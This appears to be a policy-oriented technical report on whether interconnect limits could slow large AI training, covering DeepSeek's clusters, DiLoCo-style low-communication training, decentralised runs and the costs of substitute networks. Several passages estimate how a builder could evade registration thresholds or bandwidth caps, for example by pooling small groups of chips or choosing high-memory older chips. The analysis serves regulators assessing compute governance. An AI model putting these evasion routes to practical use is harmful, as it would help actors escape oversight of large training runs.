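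DeepSeek added NVLink bridges between pairs of cards when it began working on large language models. The bridges made tensor parallelism practical within each pair, which is consistent with the formula above, but they also made the cluster less reliable. NVLink errors, mainly on the bridges, accounted for 43 per cent of the chip errors that DeepSeek recorded in a year.

The training results for a 13-billion-parameter dense model are good. A step took 64.1 seconds on 64 chips and 9.7 seconds on 512. An and colleagues report a scaling efficiency of 91 per cent, but these times give 82 per cent. If their batch size of 4,096 refers to sequences of 2,048 tokens, each chip performed about 159 trillion useful operations per second in the 64-chip run and 132 trillion in the 512-chip run. IBM's Vela cluster reached 140 trillion per chip with a model of the same size.

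The comparison is rough, but it suggests that paired chips and good software can train a model of this size about as fast as servers with NVLink switches. It is weak evidence about much larger dense models, which need either wider tensor parallelism or a longer pipeline.

DeepSeek also trained a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on the cluster. Scaling efficiency was 93 per cent on 320 chips but fell to 76 per cent on 640. For its next cluster, DeepSeek planned one network card per chip because mixture-of-experts training depends on fast exchanges among all chips.

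### Why mixture-of-experts models need fast links

Mixture-of-experts models do less computation than dense models for each byte they send. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. The chips therefore have much less computation to do while data is being transferred.

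Tensor parallelism is a poor fit for these models, because it would cut small experts into even smaller pieces that the chips process inefficiently. Developers use expert parallelism instead. According to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), each chip sends about this many numbers per exchange:

**T × K × h × (E − 1) / E**

*T* is the number of tokens on the chip, *K* the number of experts per token, *h* the number of values per token and *E* the number of chips that share the experts. Adding chips barely changes the amount of traffic, but it moves more of it from NVLink to the slower scale-out network.

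DeepSeek-V3 spreads its experts over 64 chips and sends each token to eight experts. Each token has about 7,200 values, which take one byte each on the way to the experts and two bytes each on the way back. With 4,096 tokens per chip, each chip sends about 690 megabytes per layer in a forward pass. This would take 14 milliseconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, but less than one millisecond over the 900-gigabyte-per-second NVLink of a 72-chip rack. NVIDIA reports that without optimisation these exchanges can take up to 60 per cent of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3.

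### DeepSeek-V3 on H800s

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA slowed to comply with US export rules. The H800's NVLink carries 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 450 for the H100, and DeepSeek could use about 160 of the 200. To compensate, each server had eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand cards.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how DeepSeek adapted the model and software to these links. DeepSeek trained the model without tensor parallelism, so it had to save memory in other ways. The chips recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them and kept many numbers in 8-bit form. DeepSeek divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread each stage's experts over eight servers.

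DeepSeek also restricted the model's choice of experts so that each token's eight experts are in at most four servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, then travels over NVLink to the chips that hold its experts. This at least halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic, from eight copies per token to four. The restriction may exclude some experts the model would otherwise have chosen, but the model trains with it from the start and can adapt.

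Even so, communication between servers took about as long as computation. DeepSeek overlapped the two with a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds batches into the pipeline from both ends and sends data for one piece while the chip computes another. Without this overlap, each step could have taken nearly twice as long. To handle the communication, each chip set aside 20 of its 132 processing units, leaving 112 for computation. Chips were also idle for about 2 seconds of each 19.9-second step.

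DeepSeek-V3's training reached an MFU of 43.7 per cent, or 432 trillion operations per second per chip. The figures that Scher and Thiergart use for Llama 3.1 405B imply about 39 per cent on H100s with full-speed NVLink. This comparison overstates V3's relative efficiency, because V3 did much of its arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format, while its MFU is calculated from the chip's 16-bit peak. Even so, slower NVLink did not prevent efficient training.

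Newer results for 72-chip racks support this. NVIDIA reports 1,048 trillion operations per second per chip for the same model on GB200 racks, 2.4 times DeepSeek's rate. NVLink in these racks is 4.5 times as fast as in the H800 and connects nine times as many chips, but the chips themselves are about 2.3 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which accounts for nearly all of the gain. The comparison does not isolate the network's effect, because the software and number formats also differ, but it suggests that DeepSeek's adaptations recovered most of the speed that a larger and faster scale-up group would have provided.

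DeepSeek still depended on NVLink to forward tokens. Without it, a token would have to cross InfiniBand separately for each of its experts, up to eight times instead of four. If communication already takes as long as computation, doubling the communication time would make each training step about twice as long, even if the two overlapped perfectly. A developer could reduce the slowdown by using fewer experts per token or by forwarding some data over PCIe.

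### How large does the scale-up group need to be?

*Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) calculates how training time changes with the size of the scale-up group. The calculations cover dense models of 146 billion and one trillion parameters on clusters of 16,384 to 65,536 H100s, using the best division of work for each case. They assume that every chip has its own network card. The table converts the results into extra training time.

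| Model | Scale-up group | Compared with | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 billion parameters | None | 8 chips | 76% |
| 146 billion parameters | 8 chips | 256 chips | 44% |
| 146 billion parameters | 256 chips | All chips | 4% |
| 1 trillion parameters | 8 chips, large batch | All chips | 18% |
| 1 trillion parameters | 8 chips, small batch | All chips | 54% |
| 1 trillion parameters | 256 chips | All chips | 1% |

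The smaller model loses more speed because it does less computation for each byte sent. For the trillion-parameter model, groups larger than 32 chips add little speed, so a 72-chip rack would be close to ideal. A larger batch also helps, since each chip then does more computation between gradient exchanges.

These figures come from a formula, not from measurements. The formula predicted the published chip utilisation of a trillion-parameter model to within 2 per cent but was off by 11 per cent for a model with 22 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues did not check it against a cluster without NVLink, so the 76 per cent figure extrapolates well beyond the data.

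In the model, scale-up and scale-out links can also partly compensate for each other. Raising the scale-out rate from 100 to 400 Gb/s shortened the step by 36 per cent with eight-chip groups, but by only 8 per cent with 256-chip groups. A builder who loses NVLink therefore needs a better scale-out network, and will lose more speed to badly tuned Ethernet than the previous section's estimates suggest.

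#### Rail-only networks

Wang and colleagues use the same analysis to argue that builders can leave out much of the scale-out network. With eight-way tensor parallelism, more than 75 per cent of the data stays inside the server. Most of the rest stays on one rail, which connects chips in the same position in different servers. More than 99 per cent of pairs of chips exchange no data.

They therefore propose a rail-only network, which has no spine switches between the rails. It would train dense models as fast as a full network and cost 38 to 77 per cent less. A cluster of 32,768 chips would need 256 switches instead of 1,280, each with 128 ports. A builder trying to avoid an interconnect limit would then have far fewer switches to replace.

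But a rail-only network relies on NVLink to send data between rails. The data first moves over NVLink to a chip on the destination rail, then crosses the network. This makes data exchanges in mixture-of-experts models 8 to 11 per cent slower, which is roughly the network's speed divided by NVLink's. Without NVLink, the data would move over PCIe, which is only about as fast as a modern network card, so the exchanges would take almost twice as long. A builder who avoids both NVLink switches and the switches between rails therefore can't estimate the total slowdown by adding the slowdowns from avoiding each one.

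### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, which *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calls a critical bottleneck. To generate each token, chips must exchange data in every layer. Each exchange is small, so the delay in starting it often matters more than the data rate.

The best measurement comes from *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026), which compares the same chips over fast links and over links with TCP's delays. The slower links reduced output by 47 per cent on average. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters lost 50 to 67 per cent, while a model with 8 billion lost 24 to 33 per cent. The larger models needed 257 to 484 exchanges per token, compared with about 130 for the small one. If generation takes up 70 per cent of a training run and its speed halves, the run takes 70 per cent longer.

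PCIe should do better than TCP, especially in small groups. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) tested pairs of A5000 workstation cards joined by NVLink and then by PCIe, and output changed by only about 2 per cent. This fits the earlier calculation that two chips need little bandwidth, although that calculation was for training.

A developer can also keep each copy of the model within one server, so that generation needs no fast links between servers. *PipeMax* (2026), a system for generating text when nobody is waiting for the answer, runs a 70-billion-parameter model on eight-chip servers that use PCIe, at 32 or 64 gigabytes per second, instead of NVLink.

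The largest models do not fit in one server. DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server's eight H800s. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek generates answers on 144 H800s in 18 servers connected by InfiniBand. All expert traffic goes through the network cards, even though the servers have NVLink, because this leaves more of each chip free for computation.

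However, the scale-out network limits how fast the model can generate each answer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates a theoretical upper limit of 67 tokens per second over 400 Gb/s InfiniBand and about 1,200 in a 72-chip rack. An answer of 30,000 tokens would take at least seven and a half minutes over InfiniBand and 25 seconds in the rack. Real systems are slower. DeepSeek trains the model to predict more than one token at a time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

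A developer can make up for slow answers by generating more of them at once, but the longest answers may still delay the next training step. Reinforcement learning with long answers therefore probably gains more from a large scale-up group than other kinds of training do.

### Can scale-out links replace a larger scale-up group?

Madhavan and colleagues write that scale-out networks "do not substitute for a larger scale-up domain", citing the gap in speed between the two. In their simulations, replacing copper links with optical ones that are four times as fast and connect up to 1,152 chips lets current and planned systems process prompts 2.2 to 4.5 times as fast.

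This claim is about how quickly a model can read a prompt while a user waits. The simulations keep the model fixed and do not cover training. In training, nobody waits for a single answer, so developers can use large batches and transfer data while the chips do other work. They can also design the model to suit the network, as DeepSeek did when it sent each token to at most four servers.

Training runs provide some evidence that other links can replace NVLink switches, but it is limited. DeepSeek-V3's experts were spread over eight servers, which shows that scale-out links can replace a larger scale-up group, but not that they can replace NVLink inside the server. Fire-Flyer comes closer to testing that, but its language models were small and its chips were connected in pairs by NVLink.

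A builder would also need the freedom and skill to redesign the model. Someone who continues training an existing model must keep its number of experts and layers. Developers who design models for 72-chip racks may choose more experts per token or place no limit on which servers a token can reach, and such models would lose more speed on ordinary servers. DeepSeek wrote its own communication software and pipeline schedule to avoid this loss. It has published much of that work, which reduces the effort for others.

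Even the worst estimated slowdown for dense training is much smaller than the one an interconnect limit is meant to cause. Wang and colleagues calculate that a 146-billion-parameter model takes about 2.5 times as long to train with no scale-up links as with scale-up links joining groups of 256 chips. Scher and Thiergart wanted their limit to slow even low-communication training by a factor of 100. Restricting only NVLink would make large runs more expensive, but a builder with enough chips and a good scale-out network could still complete them.

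## Can a large model be trained over very slow links?

Developers can train large models over links thousands of times slower than those in an AI cluster, including ordinary internet connections. They have done this with models of up to about 100 billion parameters. These runs used far less computation than the largest models need, and their links were still much faster than the strictest interconnect limits would allow. The methods therefore help a builder with an ordinary substitute network far more than one whose pods cannot communicate faster than 1 Mb/s.

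Ordinary training doesn't work over such links because the pods exchange gradients at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train over home connections that upload 60 Mb/s. Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which dates from 2023. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, describes its steps:

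1. Every pod starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each pod trains its copy on different text for *H* steps and sends nothing to the other pods. These are called local steps.
3. Each pod subtracts its new weights (the model's parameters) from the weights it started with.
4. The pods average these differences.
5. An outer update uses the average to change the starting weights, and all pods continue from the result.

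For *M* pods, the averaged difference is:

**Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ₀ − θₘ)**

Here *θ₀* is the set of weights at the start of the round and *θₘ* is the set of weights of pod *m* after its local steps. Simply subtracting Δ from *θ₀* would give the average of the pods' weights. DiLoCo got much better models by adding momentum, which makes each outer update also continue partly in the direction of earlier ones.

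The difference contains one number per parameter, as a gradient does, so each exchange is as large as in ordinary training, but it happens only once every *H* steps. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, 500 local steps take 52 minutes. A pod of 128 chips would still send 812 gigabytes in each exchange, but its average rate would fall from 131 gigabytes per second to 0.26.

### Smaller and smoother exchanges

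Developers can also compress the differences by using fewer bits for each number or sending only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained with both methods. Each participant sends only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block. This takes 896 bits per block, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send every number at 32-bit precision.

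The participant keeps the changes it did not send and adds them to the next round's difference. A small change that persists over several rounds therefore grows until it is large enough to send. This technique, called error feedback, is the main reason such strong compression does little harm.

With 30 local steps between exchanges, Covenant-72B's participants sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged 32-bit gradients at every step, or 2,200 times less than with 16-bit gradients. Scher and Thiergart assumed a 10,000-fold saving when they proposed their 1 Mb/s limit. That was more cautious than this run required, but longer intervals between exchanges could eliminate the margin.

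DiLoCo lowers the average traffic but not the peak, because all pods send their full differences at the same time. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The chips continue computing while a fragment is in transit and apply the averaged result a few steps later. In Google's 2026 experiments, the pods exchanged each of the model's 24 fragments once every 24 steps and had two steps to deliver it. Epoch AI puts the total saving from Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers at about 100 times.

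Google's newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also avoids waiting for slow or broken pods. A central program collects fragments from the pods that are ready and gives more weight to pods that have processed more text. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight pods did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that continues without the failed chips.

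### Pipelines over the internet

DiLoCo requires every pod to have enough memory for the whole model. SWARM, a method from 2023, instead gives each machine a few layers, as in ordinary pipeline parallelism, and moves work to other machines when one fails. It suits large models because doubling the number of values per token in each layer doubles the data the machines send but roughly quadruples the arithmetic they do.

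According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis has compressed the activations by up to 100 times and trained a model of 8 billion parameters this way. Scher and Thiergart assumed about the same reduction when they calculated how fast a pipeline between pods could run under their limit.

The largest claim for a pipeline is in Cruz's *Orion-100B*, which describes an early training run of a model with 100 billion parameters. The model is split into 16 stages, each running on a single A100, at different sites. Cruz reports an MFU of more than 30 per cent and about 65 per cent of the speed of a comparable data centre. These are the developer's own figures, and an early run can't show how good the finished model would be.

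### How much worse is the model?

When pods train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and the average of those copies may be worse than any one of them. The resulting loss in quality depends on the number of pods, the number of local steps and the size of the model.

The main evidence on the number of pods comes from a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues of scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's quality from its size and training computation. From its results, Epoch AI estimates that using eight pods instead of one lowers quality as much as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If the trend continued, a developer with 10,000 pods would need about six times as much computation to reach the same quality as with one cluster. But Charles and colleagues also found that this loss of quality shrinks as models grow, so it would be smaller for the large models that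 a regulator would worry about most.

Google's newer tests with eight pods found almost no loss of performance. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters scored similarly to ordinarily trained models of the same size. Mixture-of-experts models also did about as well. Douillard's (2026) summary of the work, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, gives average benchmark scores of 64.1 per cent for the new method and 64.4 per cent for ordinary training.

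The results for long intervals are less consistent. The original DiLoCo experiments found only a small loss with 500 local steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a much larger loss for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on eight separate chips. The table shows perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better), and the share of time the chips spent computing when the links between them were apparently 100 Mb/s.

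| Local steps | Perplexity | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.65 | 36% |
| 500 | 22.67 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 28.17 | 85% |

Perplexity rose more when local steps increased from 100 to 500 than it fell when the training text tripled from 10 billion to 30 billion tokens, which lowered it only to 15.52. The model was small and the run short, so the pods had few chances to correct their drift. Larger models probably lose less. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a developer could lengthen the interval indefinitely to fit under a limit.

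### The largest runs

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies using these methods to link their own distant data centres and communities using them to pool chips over the internet. The table includes both.

| Run | Parameters | Chips | Links | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s at 14 nodes | Internet | Computing 82 to 84% of the time |
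| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | 160 chips in 20 nodes | 1 Gb/s | 357 times better communication efficiency than AllReduce |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | At least eight B200s per participant | Internet | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Google | 12 billion | Google's own chips in four US regions | 2 to 5 Gb/s | More than 20 times as fast as ordinary synchronisation |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Single A100s in 16 stages | Internet | About 65% of data-centre speed |

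INTELLECT-1 has a range because two sources give different times. Participants computed for 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 7 minutes according to Epoch AI, or 8.3 minutes according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). The DiLoCoX figure comes from its developer, 0G, and measures communication rather than model quality.

Covenant-72B is the best evidence on quality at this size. Lidin and colleagues trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens and compared it with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6 against 84.3.

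This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two models learned from different text and, as Clark points out in *ImportAI 449*, Llama 2 dates from 2023. Better data and training methods since then may have made up for a loss caused by the slow links. Still, the run shows that any such loss is too small to ruin a model of this size.

Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, about one eightieth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B, so it does not show that a leading model can be trained over slow links. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest completed internet runs had used about one thousandth as much computation as the largest models, although the computation used in internet runs was growing 20-fold each year, compared with fivefold for leading models. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can collect enough chips to catch up this decade, but thinks slow links are unlikely to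 stop them. A builder who wants to evade a network limit and already owns thousands of chips would not need to recruit volunteers.

### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether an interconnect limit could be used to distinguish training from answering users, and whether DiLoCo would defeat such a limit. They rented two servers connected by one 100 Gb/s Ethernet link without RDMA. Each server had two A100s on PCIe cards and no NVLink. Software on both servers recorded traffic every 15 seconds, and the published rates are mostly five-minute averages.

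For ordinary training, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 400 steps, and then a small mixture-of-experts model. Both runs used fully sharded data parallelism across the two servers and sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between them.

Answering users took far less bandwidth. Text requests to a 70-billion-parameter model produced about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation, at one request every two seconds, reached 700 kilobytes per second. Video had longer pauses between bursts because each clip took more computation. All three stayed below 1 megabyte per second once the models were loaded.

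In the DiLoCo test, each server trained the Llama model alone for 500 steps between exchanges. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Instead of a steady 2 gigabytes per second, the servers sent nothing between occasional bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. An alarm set at 1 megabyte per second still detected these bursts easily.

#### Speed under the limit

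Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not publish a training speed under their hard limit of 1 megabyte per second, but they suggest a 100-fold slowdown as an example of what a sensible limit would cause.

The runs' traffic totals give a rough estimate of the slowdown. At 2 gigabytes per second, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes take about an hour and a half to send, which is presumably how long that run lasted. At 1 megabyte per second, they would take 116 days, or 2,000 times as long. The DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours at that lower speed. If its computation also took an hour and a half, the limit would slow it by a factor of about 20.

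That version of DiLoCo did not compress the data it exchanged. Compression as strong as Covenant-72B's would reduce the 100 gigabytes to between 0.7 and 1.4 gigabytes, depending on whether the original numbers had 32 or 16 bits. The link could carry that in 11 to 23 minutes, well within the length of the run. Nobody has tried this on the two servers, but the calculation suggests that a limit of 1 megabyte per second would not prevent training at this small scale with the best published methods.

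#### What four chips can show

The test shows that the gap between training and answering users appears in real traffic, with ordinary software and several kinds of model, and that basic DiLoCo leaves a visible pattern.

The rate that two A100s need is a poor guide to the rates in a large cluster. The rate a pod needs is the size of each exchange divided by the time between exchanges. Two A100s take a long time to compute 500 steps, so they need a low rate for a model of a given size. A pod of 128 newer chips would finish much sooner, and would probably train a larger model.

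The test also can't show how much quality DiLoCo loses, because 100 gigabytes allows only three to six exchanges of 16 to 32 gigabytes each, and copies of a model on two servers can't diverge in as many ways as copies on a hundred pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that companies often use dozens of chips together to answer users, which may produce more traffic than their tests did. They did not test reinforcement learning or the many small experiments that take up much of a developer's computing time. Their monitor covered only the main Ethernet card and PCIe. Its alarms could miss bursts shorter than 15 seconds, though a hard limit would not depend on the sampling rate.

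### Can regulators ignore chips with slow links?

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that a regulator cannot safely leave small groups of chips unmonitored, even if they have only ordinary internet connections.

The simulation examines a draft international agreement from 2025 that would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have links with a combined rate above 25 Gb/s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose that rate because it is faster than almost any home connection, and people considered home connections too slow for training. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a US organisation where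 Rahman works.) The agreement would forbid small groups from training a large model together, but an inspector who found one group might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

Rahman assumes connections of 100 Mb/s with a delay of a tenth of a second, and runs of up to two years. The simulation multiplies the raw computation by an efficiency factor:

**η = η(H) × η(comp) × η(rep) × η(act)**

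The four terms account for losses from local steps, from compression, from averaging many copies of the model, and from compressing activations if a pipeline spans several groups. Their product, *η*, is the share of the computation that is as useful as computation in a single cluster. For a 250-billion-parameter model with 50 local steps, the first term is about 0.91. Rahman sets the second at 0.99, based on Covenant-72B. The third is usually the most important and ranges from 0.15 to 0.90.

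| Useful computation | Hardware | Efficiency (*η*) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 2 groups of 16 H100s | 80% | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 groups of 16 GH200s | 37% | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 groups of 50 A100s | 15% | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 groups of 16 H100s | 39% | $3.8 billion |

These runs would cross the thresholds in several laws and proposals, but the models would be worse than the first column suggests. Each group has limited memory, so the developer would have to train a fairly small model on far more text than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the run of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model no better than one from an ideal run of 2.1 × 10²⁵. That estimate may overstate the loss when the amount of excess text is moderate, because developers often prefer smaller models that are cheaper to use.

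The figures for the largest runs are also uncertain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency terms to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times more copies. The last row also depends on pipelines that span two groups, and Rahman describes results for such pipelines as particularly sensitive to the assumptions. The conclusion that a developer could pass 10²⁴ operations is much more reliable, because that run needs only two groups.

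The draft measured clusters only by computing speed, so an evader could choose older chips with a lot of memory, such as 50 A100s instead of 16 H100s. Rahman therefore recommends that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the chips' fast memory. An evader would then need about five times as many groups to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI's earlier summary says the cost would nearly double.

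### A substitute network or a strict limit

Rahman also calculates how the hardware cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations depends on the links:

| Speed per group | Hardware cost |
|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | $13 million |
| 100 Mb/s | $31 million |
| 30 Mb/s | $119 million |
| 10 Mb/s | $2.8 billion |

As bandwidth falls, the cost rises slowly at first and then very steeply below 30 Mb/s. The limit of 1 Mb/s for 128 chips would allow each chip only one eightieth of the rate in the last row, where 16 chips share 10 Mb/s. The simulation shows that regulators can't ignore chips with internet connections, but it does not show that training would work under a strict interconnect limit. Rahman calls bandwidth caps impractical because nobody could stop the owners of hidden sites from buying ordinary broadband.

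The Llama example shows the same difference for larger pods. The table below gives the data rate that a pod of 128 H100s would need with each method, and how much slower it would train on a 1 Gb/s link and under a limit of 1 Mb/s. The figures apply if chips keep computing during transfers, and they don't account for any loss of quality.

| Method | Rate needed | Slowdown at 1 Gb/s | Slowdown at 1 Mb/s |
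|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s | About 1,000 times | About 1 million times |
| DiLoCo, 500 local steps | 262 MB/s | 2 times | 2,100 times |
| Covenant-72B's settings (30 local steps, compressed) | 60 MB/s | None | 480 times |
| 500 local steps with the same compression | 3.6 MB/s | None | 29 times |

Any of the three low-communication methods would suit a builder with a substitute network. One ordinary 1 Gb/s Ethernet link per pod would be enough for two of them, and two links per pod would nearly be enough for the third. The builder would not need RDMA or careful tuning between pods, so the losses on badly managed Ethernet would hardly matter there.

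Under a limit of 1 Mb/s, even the most favourable method would lengthen a two-month training run to almost five years. Rahman estimates that no run should last more than about two years, even if regulation slowed progress considerably, because someone who started later with better chips and methods would finish first. Without such regulation, the estimated maximum is four and a half months.

However, the strict limit has less margin than the earlier calculations suggested. Scher and Thiergart aimed for a 100-fold slowdown, and the last method in the table would reduce it to 29-fold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a default of 1 to 10 Mb/s, and at 10 Mb/s the slowdown would be only about threefold. The last method combines two techniques that nobody has tested together at this scale, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* gives some reason to expect a loss of quality. The table also assumes that the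 averaged update is as small as the one each pod sends. In Covenant-72B, every participant downloaded the compressed updates of all the others, so incoming traffic grew with the number of participants. The last row is therefore optimistic for an evader, but these are engineering problems that further research could reduce.

### Reinforcement learning and generated text

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over slow links because most of the computation goes into generating answers. In the asynchronous form that Epoch AI describes, many machines generate answers with an outdated copy of the model, often two to five updates old. A smaller group of machines scores the answers, trains the model and sends out new weights. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated answers did about four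 times as much computation as those that trained the model.

The answers would fit under almost any limit, but the new weights might not. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes. A 100 Mb/s connection delivers that in about an hour and a half. At 1 Mb/s it would take six days, and the machines would generate most of their answers with a badly outdated model.

A developer could avoid this by sending smaller updates. With LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, training changes only a small set of weights. If these were 1 per cent of the model, sending an update would take about an hour and a half even at 1 Mb/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list reinforcement learning and LoRA among the methods that an interconnect limit might not stop. Both usually start from a trained model, so a developer under the limit could use them to improve an existing model but not to create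 a large new one.

Generating text for later training needs even less communication, because the model that generates the text does not change. A pod of 128 H100s generates about 250 billion tokens per year at the 8,000 tokens per second in Scher and Thiergart's example. Ten such pods could generate 2.5 trillion tokens in a year, more than twice as many as Covenant-72B was trained on.

Someone would still have to train a model on that text, but a single pod might be enough. At an MFU of 40 per cent, 128 H100s could complete 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft agreement would ban training, in about seven and a half months. A rack of 72 Rubin chips could do it in about 100 days. Neither run would send anything to another pod, so only smaller pods or checks on the work inside them could prevent it.

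## What would a substitute network cost a whole training run?

For a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, well-tuned Ethernet would add at most about 11 days and $6 million compared with the best networks. Worse substitutes could add as much as seven months, though an owner with enough chips could avoid most of that delay. Training would take years only if it complied with a strict interconnect limit.

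### One run in days and dollars

Llama 3.1 405B is a useful example because Meta published details of its training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,384 H100s. In the main phase, each chip did about 400 trillion useful operations per second, roughly 40 per cent of its peak. At that rate, the time formula gives 67 days. Faults and maintenance accounted for less than 10 per cent of the elapsed time, so the run would take at most 75 calendar days.

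Newer runs are larger. Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The percentages below should apply roughly to larger runs, but dollar costs would grow with the size of the run.

Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, assume that an H100 costs its owner $1.42 per hour. At that rate, the 26.4 million chip-hours in this run cost about $37 million. That figure leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs.

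Suppose a worse network reduces the MFU from 40 to 36 per cent. The run then takes 11 per cent longer, or 75 days instead of 67, and costs $4 million more. The owner would need about 1,800 more chips, an increase of 11 per cent, to finish in 67 days.

The real number is slightly higher, because adding chips also lowers the MFU. When Meta doubled its cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 chips without enlarging the batch, the useful rate per chip fell by 7 per cent. If that trend continued, the owner would need about 2,000 more chips. Patel and Nishball put the full price of an eight-chip H100 server, with its share of networking and storage, at about $250,000, so the extra chips would cost $64 million. The owner could use them for other work afterwards, but an owner who can wait eight days doesn't need to buy them.

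Better software can outweigh a loss of this size. Patel and Nishball trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s with successive versions of NVIDIA's software, and MFU rose from 34 to 54 per cent during 2024. A builder with tuned Ethernet and the newer software would probably have trained faster than one with InfiniBand and the older version.

### Comparing the losses

The table applies the losses from the earlier sections to this run. The baseline is 67 days on a good network, whether Ethernet or InfiniBand, since Meta tuned its Ethernet cluster to match InfiniBand. The chip numbers don't include the fall in MFU as a cluster grows, so the largest ones are too low.

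| Network or method | Training time | Length of run | Chips needed to finish in 67 days | Cost of chip time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned Ethernet | 0 to 17% longer | 67 to 79 days | 16,400 to 19,200 | $37 to 44 million | Measured on up to 512 chips |
| Untuned Ethernet | 20 to 60% longer | 81 to 107 days | 19,700 to 26,200 | $45 to 60 million | Partly measured, partly estimated |
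| Plain TCP | 2 to 4 times as long | 134 to 268 days | 33,000 to 66,000 | $75 to 150 million | Estimated from measured data rates |
| No NVLink switches | 16 to 90% longer | 78 to 127 days | 19,000 to 31,000 | $43 to 71 million | Estimated |
| Low-communication training, 1 Gb/s per pod | 1 to 3 times as long | 67 to 201 days | 16,400 to 49,000 | $37 to 112 million | Estimated from smaller runs and a simulation |
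| Training within the 1 Mb/s limit | 29 to 128 times as long | 5 to 24 years | More chips hardly help | $37 million to $1.1 billion | Estimated |

The range for a cluster without NVLink switches is specific to this model. Llama has 16,384 values per token, more than the model in the earlier example, so it does more computation for each byte the chips exchange. Eight H100s would need 63 gigabytes per second each, but PCIe provides only about 54. The run would take 16 per cent longer if the chips could overlap all transfers with computation and 90 per cent longer if they could overlap none. Network cards use the same PCIe connections, so the real slowdown could be greater.

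The main uncertainty in low-communication training is the quality of the model. The 16,384 chips would form 128 pods of 128. If the trend Epoch AI drew from earlier experiments held, 128 pods would need about 2.6 times as much computation as a single cluster to reach the same quality. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about three times as much over 100 Mb/s connections as in one place. These estimates may be too pessimistic for a model this large, because the loss of quality from low-communication training seems to shrink as models grow.

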